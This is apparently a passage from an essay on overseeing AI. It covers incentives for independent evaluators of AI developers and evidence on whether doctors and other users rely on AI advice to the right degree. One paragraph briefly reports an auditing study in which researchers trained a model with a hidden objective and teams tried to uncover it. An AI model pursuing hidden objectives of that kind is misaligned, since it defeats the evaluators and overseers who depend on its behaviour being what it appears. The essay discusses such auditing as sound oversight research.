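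Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Competition between these regulators might produce better methods, but it might also reward leniency if developers can choose among them. Under the proposal, the government would prevent this by withdrawing licences, so it would have to be able to tell a lenient regulator from a good one.

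As first introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also make a bad certificate more dangerous, because the certificate could mislead customers and then weaken their claims for compensation.

### Applying Gujarat's methods to AI

In Gujarat, the plants could no longer choose their auditors. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, and Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. Random assignment would be harder with AI, because only a few organisations have the skills and they specialise in different areas. But a public body could choose from a list of qualified evaluators, and somebody other than the developer could vet their staff for security.

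The central fund freed auditors from depending on the plants for their fees. Transluce avoids the same dependence by not charging OpenAI. But evaluators also depend on developers for access, and without it they have nothing to study. Because there are so few leading developers, an evaluator that offends one cannot easily replace it.

A simple model shows why the number of clients matters. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients. If she reports a violation, she loses that client and keeps n − 1. If she hides it, a second inspector catches her with probability r, and she loses her licence and every client. Otherwise she keeps all n. On average, hiding the violation leaves her with n × (1 − r) clients, so honesty pays when

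n − 1 > n × (1 − r), which simplifies to r > 1 ÷ n

A pollution auditor with 50 clients has reason to be honest if inspectors would catch more than 2 per cent of her lies. For an AI evaluator with four clients, the figure is 25 per cent. Conscience and concern for reputation would lower both figures, but the comparison suggests that AI evaluators need either much more frequent checking than pollution auditors or a right of access that no developer can withdraw.

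Nobody routinely repeats evaluators' work, partly because a judgement such as "training did not reward the model for deceiving us" is harder to measure again than dust. One way to check evaluators is to give two teams the same evidence and compare the conclusions each reaches before seeing the other's. Another is to test them on a problem whose answer somebody already knows. In 2025 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data. Four teams provide only weak evidence about how much access matters, but regulators could use the same method to identify competent evaluators, and pay more to those who find the planted faults.

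Some developers have accepted a different safeguard, in which evaluators keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. MINT Lab quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, in one such arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to cheat, but it does not show whether the evaluator is careful or honest.

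Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could punish them based on an auditor's reading. An AI evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on bad publicity. If OpenAI's assessors found a dangerous fault in an internal model, the company's board committee might be the only body outside management that knew about it.

There would be better evidence that embedded evaluation works if an evaluator published something damaging and the developer invited it back, or if a developer delayed a model because of an evaluator's findings. A series of favourable reports would not show that it works, because Gujarat's old system produced plenty of those. Governments could also run an experiment like the one in Gujarat, by having a second team repeat a random sample of assessments and publishing how often the results differed. Some evidence will come sooner from Transluce, which starts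 six weeks at OpenAI in early December and has promised to report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

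## Do people rely on AI to the right degree?

An honest evaluator can tell the public how often a model fails, but a doctor looking at its suggestion for one patient still has to decide whether to accept it. She can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Governments and companies often say they want people to trust AI more, which would help with only the second error. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, called more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, and thinks the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Her trust also depends on the task. She would trust one teacher she knows to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

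Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, an O'Neill lecture, adds that misplaced trust doesn't benefit the people who place it, though it can benefit those who deceive them. An AI company may likewise profit from trust that its customers should withhold.

### Too much and too little

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability at the task justifies. The idea comes from research on older kinds of automation, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

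People can match their reliance to a system's average performance and still rely on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor accepts 90 of its suggestions, chosen at random. On average, she will accept nine of the ten wrong suggestions and reject nine correct ones. Lee and See therefore also consider how closely trust follows changes in a machine's capability, and whether people distinguish between its functions.

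*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines a person's trust in a model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and an attractive interface, so people who trust the model because of the interface will often be right. But their trust is unwarranted, because they would trust the model just as much if the company made it worse and left the interface alone. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the model's real quality, and seeing whether their trust changes too.

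Unwarranted trust can turn out well, as when a traveller relies on milk inspectors who happen to be honest. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes this point by distinguishing appropriate trust from warranted trust. The difference matters most when a developer updates a model, because people who were right to trust it only by luck have no reason to notice if it gets worse.

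### When an answer is worth checking

Coleman's condition helps a person decide whether to rely on something at all. Someone who already uses an AI model has to make a smaller decision about each answer, which is whether to check it before acting. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose the traveller's AI agent gets 5 per cent of bookings wrong, a wrong booking costs her 200, and checking one takes time she values at 5. Without checking, she can expect to lose 0.05 × 200 = 10 per booking, so she should check. If a mistake would cost her only 50, perhaps because the ticket is refundable, the expected loss is 2.5 and checking would waste her time. She should check when a mistake would cost her more than 100.

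This calculation assumes that checking always catches the error. If she spots only 40 per cent of wrong bookings, checking saves her an average of 4 when the loss is 200, which is less than the check costs. A second look by someone who doesn't know what to look for may therefore not be worth the cost. The rule also leaves out the chance that a checker will mistake a correct answer for a wrong one.

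The other assumption is that she knows the error rate for this task. Suppose that four-fifths of her bookings are simple, and the agent gets 1 per cent of those wrong and 21 per cent of the complicated ones. The average is still 5 per cent. With 200 at stake, checking nothing costs her an average of 10 per booking, and checking everything costs 5. Checking only the complicated bookings costs 2.6 (1 for the checks and 1.6 for mistakes in the simple bookings). Knowing where the agent tends to fail therefore lets her cut her costs to about half those of checking everything.

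People seem to take the effort of checking into account when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The influence of attitude is harder to defend, because liking a technology is not evidence that its output is correct.

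At work, the person who checks an AI's output may not be the one who suffers from its errors. A doctor who has a minute for each scan lacks the time to check the AI's reading, and the patient bears most of the loss from a missed tumour. Suppose the loss is 200 but the doctor would bear only 20 of it. At a 5 per cent error rate, she would weigh an expected loss of 1 from not checking against a loss of 5 from checking, and might skip a check that her patient would want.

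### Signs of competence that a language model can imitate

People who don't know a source's error rate usually look for other signs that it is reliable. In 2010 Dan Sperber and colleagues used the term epistemic vigilance for the ways people guard against being misled by others. For instance, people consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already believe.

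Several of the signs people use to decide whether to trust AI are reasonable evidence about a person. Someone usually has to study medicine before she can talk about it fluently. A colleague who is often confident and wrong will lose her reputation, so her confidence is some evidence that she is right. A specialist who can explain a rare disease can probably treat a common one. Someone who talks like the listener may share his background and friends, and those friends would hear about it if she cheated him.

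A language model has learned these ways of writing from text by people, and can produce them easily whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose that people who know a subject sound fluent 90 per cent of the time, and people who don't know it sound fluent 15 per cent of the time. If a listener starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a speaker knows the subject, hearing her speak fluently should raise it to about 86 per cent. But if a model is fluent in 99 per cent of its correct answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones, a fluent answer should raise a 50 per cent estimate that the model is right to only 50.3 per cent.

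Apparent expertise is also less informative, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites research in which AI helped workers with tasks within its abilities but made them perform worse on tasks beyond its abilities. It also cites evidence that adding speech to text makes a system seem more human, and that a system's use of "I" can affect how accurate people think it is. Such cues encourage people to treat a service as a friend, a mistake Schneier warns about.

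*Caveat Usor*, a philosophical paper on epistemic vigilance towards AI, proposes that people can have what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude towards an AI system, but should be ready to suspend that attitude when they see signs that the system is unreliable. They don't need to search constantly for such signs, and doing so would be incompatible with trust.

The proposal works well when errors are visible, such as when a navigation app directs a driver into a river. But a language model may state a wrong dose exactly as it would state the right one. When it does, the error won't trigger this kind of vigilance, so someone who stands to lose a lot has to check even when nothing looks wrong. The paper's advice therefore suits the booking with 50 at stake better than the one with 200.

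### Doctors with faulty advice

Training does not seem to protect professionals fully from faulty AI advice. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to assess its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they report that, among the 44 participants, those given sound advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether faulty advice was worse than none. The faulty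 advice was also wrong in half of the cases, an error rate few hospitals would accept.

Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists very little reason to defer that much.

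### Explanations, sources and stated doubt

Developers often try to help users by showing why a model gave its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5 points) and from a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

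Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis, so better advice may explain much of the improvement. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model about 30 per cent of the time with either format. One analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. Another, limited to cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit, though it left out many of the cases where the advice could make a difference.

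Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises several older experiments with similar results. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. According to his summary, people were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice.

An AI system's sources can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The table shows what happened when the physician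 and the system initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 adopted the AI's answer (76.9%) | 17 of 50 adopted it (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept their own answer (34.8%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

The sources were generally useful evidence, since the system was right about 93 per cent of the time when most raters thought a source supported its answer, and 66 per cent otherwise. But when the system was wrong, a passage that seemed relevant often persuaded physicians to give up a correct answer. This finding rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the sources at random, so physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

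Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of relying too much on AI, but the physicians in their study also relied on it too little. The physicians abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one 17 times, and failed to adopt its correct answer 61 times. The system alone was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time. This would be a bad policy for a clinic, because the study used questions for which the system had found relevant material, and physicians treating real patients aren't given a list of possible answers. Abandoning a correct answer may also do more harm than failing to correct a wrong one. Still, a reform that only made these physicians more suspicious of the system could have lowered their accuracy.

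An AI can help users by saying when it is unsure, if those answers are more likely to be wrong. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were right more often, although they still accepted some wrong answers. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. Putting the same warning on every answer would not provide this benefit, because users would still not know which answers to check.

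### Good advice that people reject

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) provides the clearest recent sign of under-reliance. It compared a version of an AI that only reasoned with an agent that used tools in a way physicians could verify. Physicians distrusted correct output from the reasoning-only version 37 times (52.9 per cent) and from the agent 5 times (4.6 per cent). They trusted wrong output at more similar rates, 27.4 per cent for the reasoning-only version and 23.9 per cent for the agent. Showing physicians work they could verify apparently reduced their unjustified doubts far more than their unjustified trust, although both comparisons rest on small numbers.

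Under-reliance may also explain why adding AI sometimes changes little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Physicians with access scored 76 per cent and those without 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected its good advice, while others may not have known how to ask for it.

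Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Yasseri and colleagues cite a wider review that similarly found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

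### What people say and what they do

Surveys usually ask about trust in AI in general, but O'Neill points out that someone asked whether they trust teachers could reasonably answer, "To do what?" In late 2024 and early 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. They treated trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. By this measure, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI (39 per cent in advanced economies and 57 per cent in emerging ones), yet 66 per cent said they used it regularly.

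Questions about companies measure a different kind of trust. In 2024, the polling firm Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 47 per cent did. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 Americans that year how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59 per cent had little or none. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show any effect it had on public opinion.

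Using AI without trusting it can be sensible. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of the output (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent). A developer who expects mistakes can easily check the code by running it.

The Melbourne survey contains less reassuring evidence. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Not checking is sometimes right, as when little is at stake, and the survey does not show how serious the mistakes were. But low stated trust evidently does not ensure that people check AI's output. Opinion polls can't show whether people rely on AI too much, because they don't compare the output people accept with what is correct.

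### Leaving it to users or building it in

The evidence is against relying on users alone to calibrate their trust in AI. Trained physicians followed errors planted in AI advice, experienced radiologists deferred to wrong AI suggestions, and an individual user rarely sees enough cases to learn a model's error rate for each task. If an organisation asks people to do checks that are impossible and then blames them for failing, they become "moral crumple zones", like Uber's safety driver.

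Institutions can help people decide when to rely on AI. A hospital can measure error rates on its own patients, tell doctors which kinds of scan the software handles badly, and give them time to check those. Products can make answers easier to check, for example by showing the exact sentence in a source that is supposed to establish an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance, but many physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up correct answers even though they had decided first.

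Human approval is a weak safeguard on its own because, as Lumbroso points out, a person can approve an agent's work without understanding any of it. He wants each important choice to come with a reason that another person could test.

Developers may not build the most useful safeguards unless they are required to. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company competing for users will be tempted to remove a step that annoys them, even if it prevents mistakes. Hospitals, employers and regulators can insist on keeping the step, because they see many users' errors and may have to pay for them.

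But most of the evidence for such safeguards comes from short experiments with written cases. A better test would randomly assign clinics to train their doctors, use a product with built-in checks, do both, or do neither. After a year, researchers could compare how often doctors in each group accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, how long they took, and what happened to their patients. The trial would have to be large, because in Chanda and colleagues' study a physician was right and the AI wrong in 48 of 736 decisions. At that rate, researchers would need about 15,000 decisions to obtain 1,000 of that kind.

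Clinics could also run a version of Jacovi and colleagues' test on practice cases, giving doctors a worse model without telling them and checking whether they relied on it less. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. If training alone made doctors rely less on the worse model, without making them reject more good advice from the better one, the case for letting users judge how much to rely on a model would be stronger.
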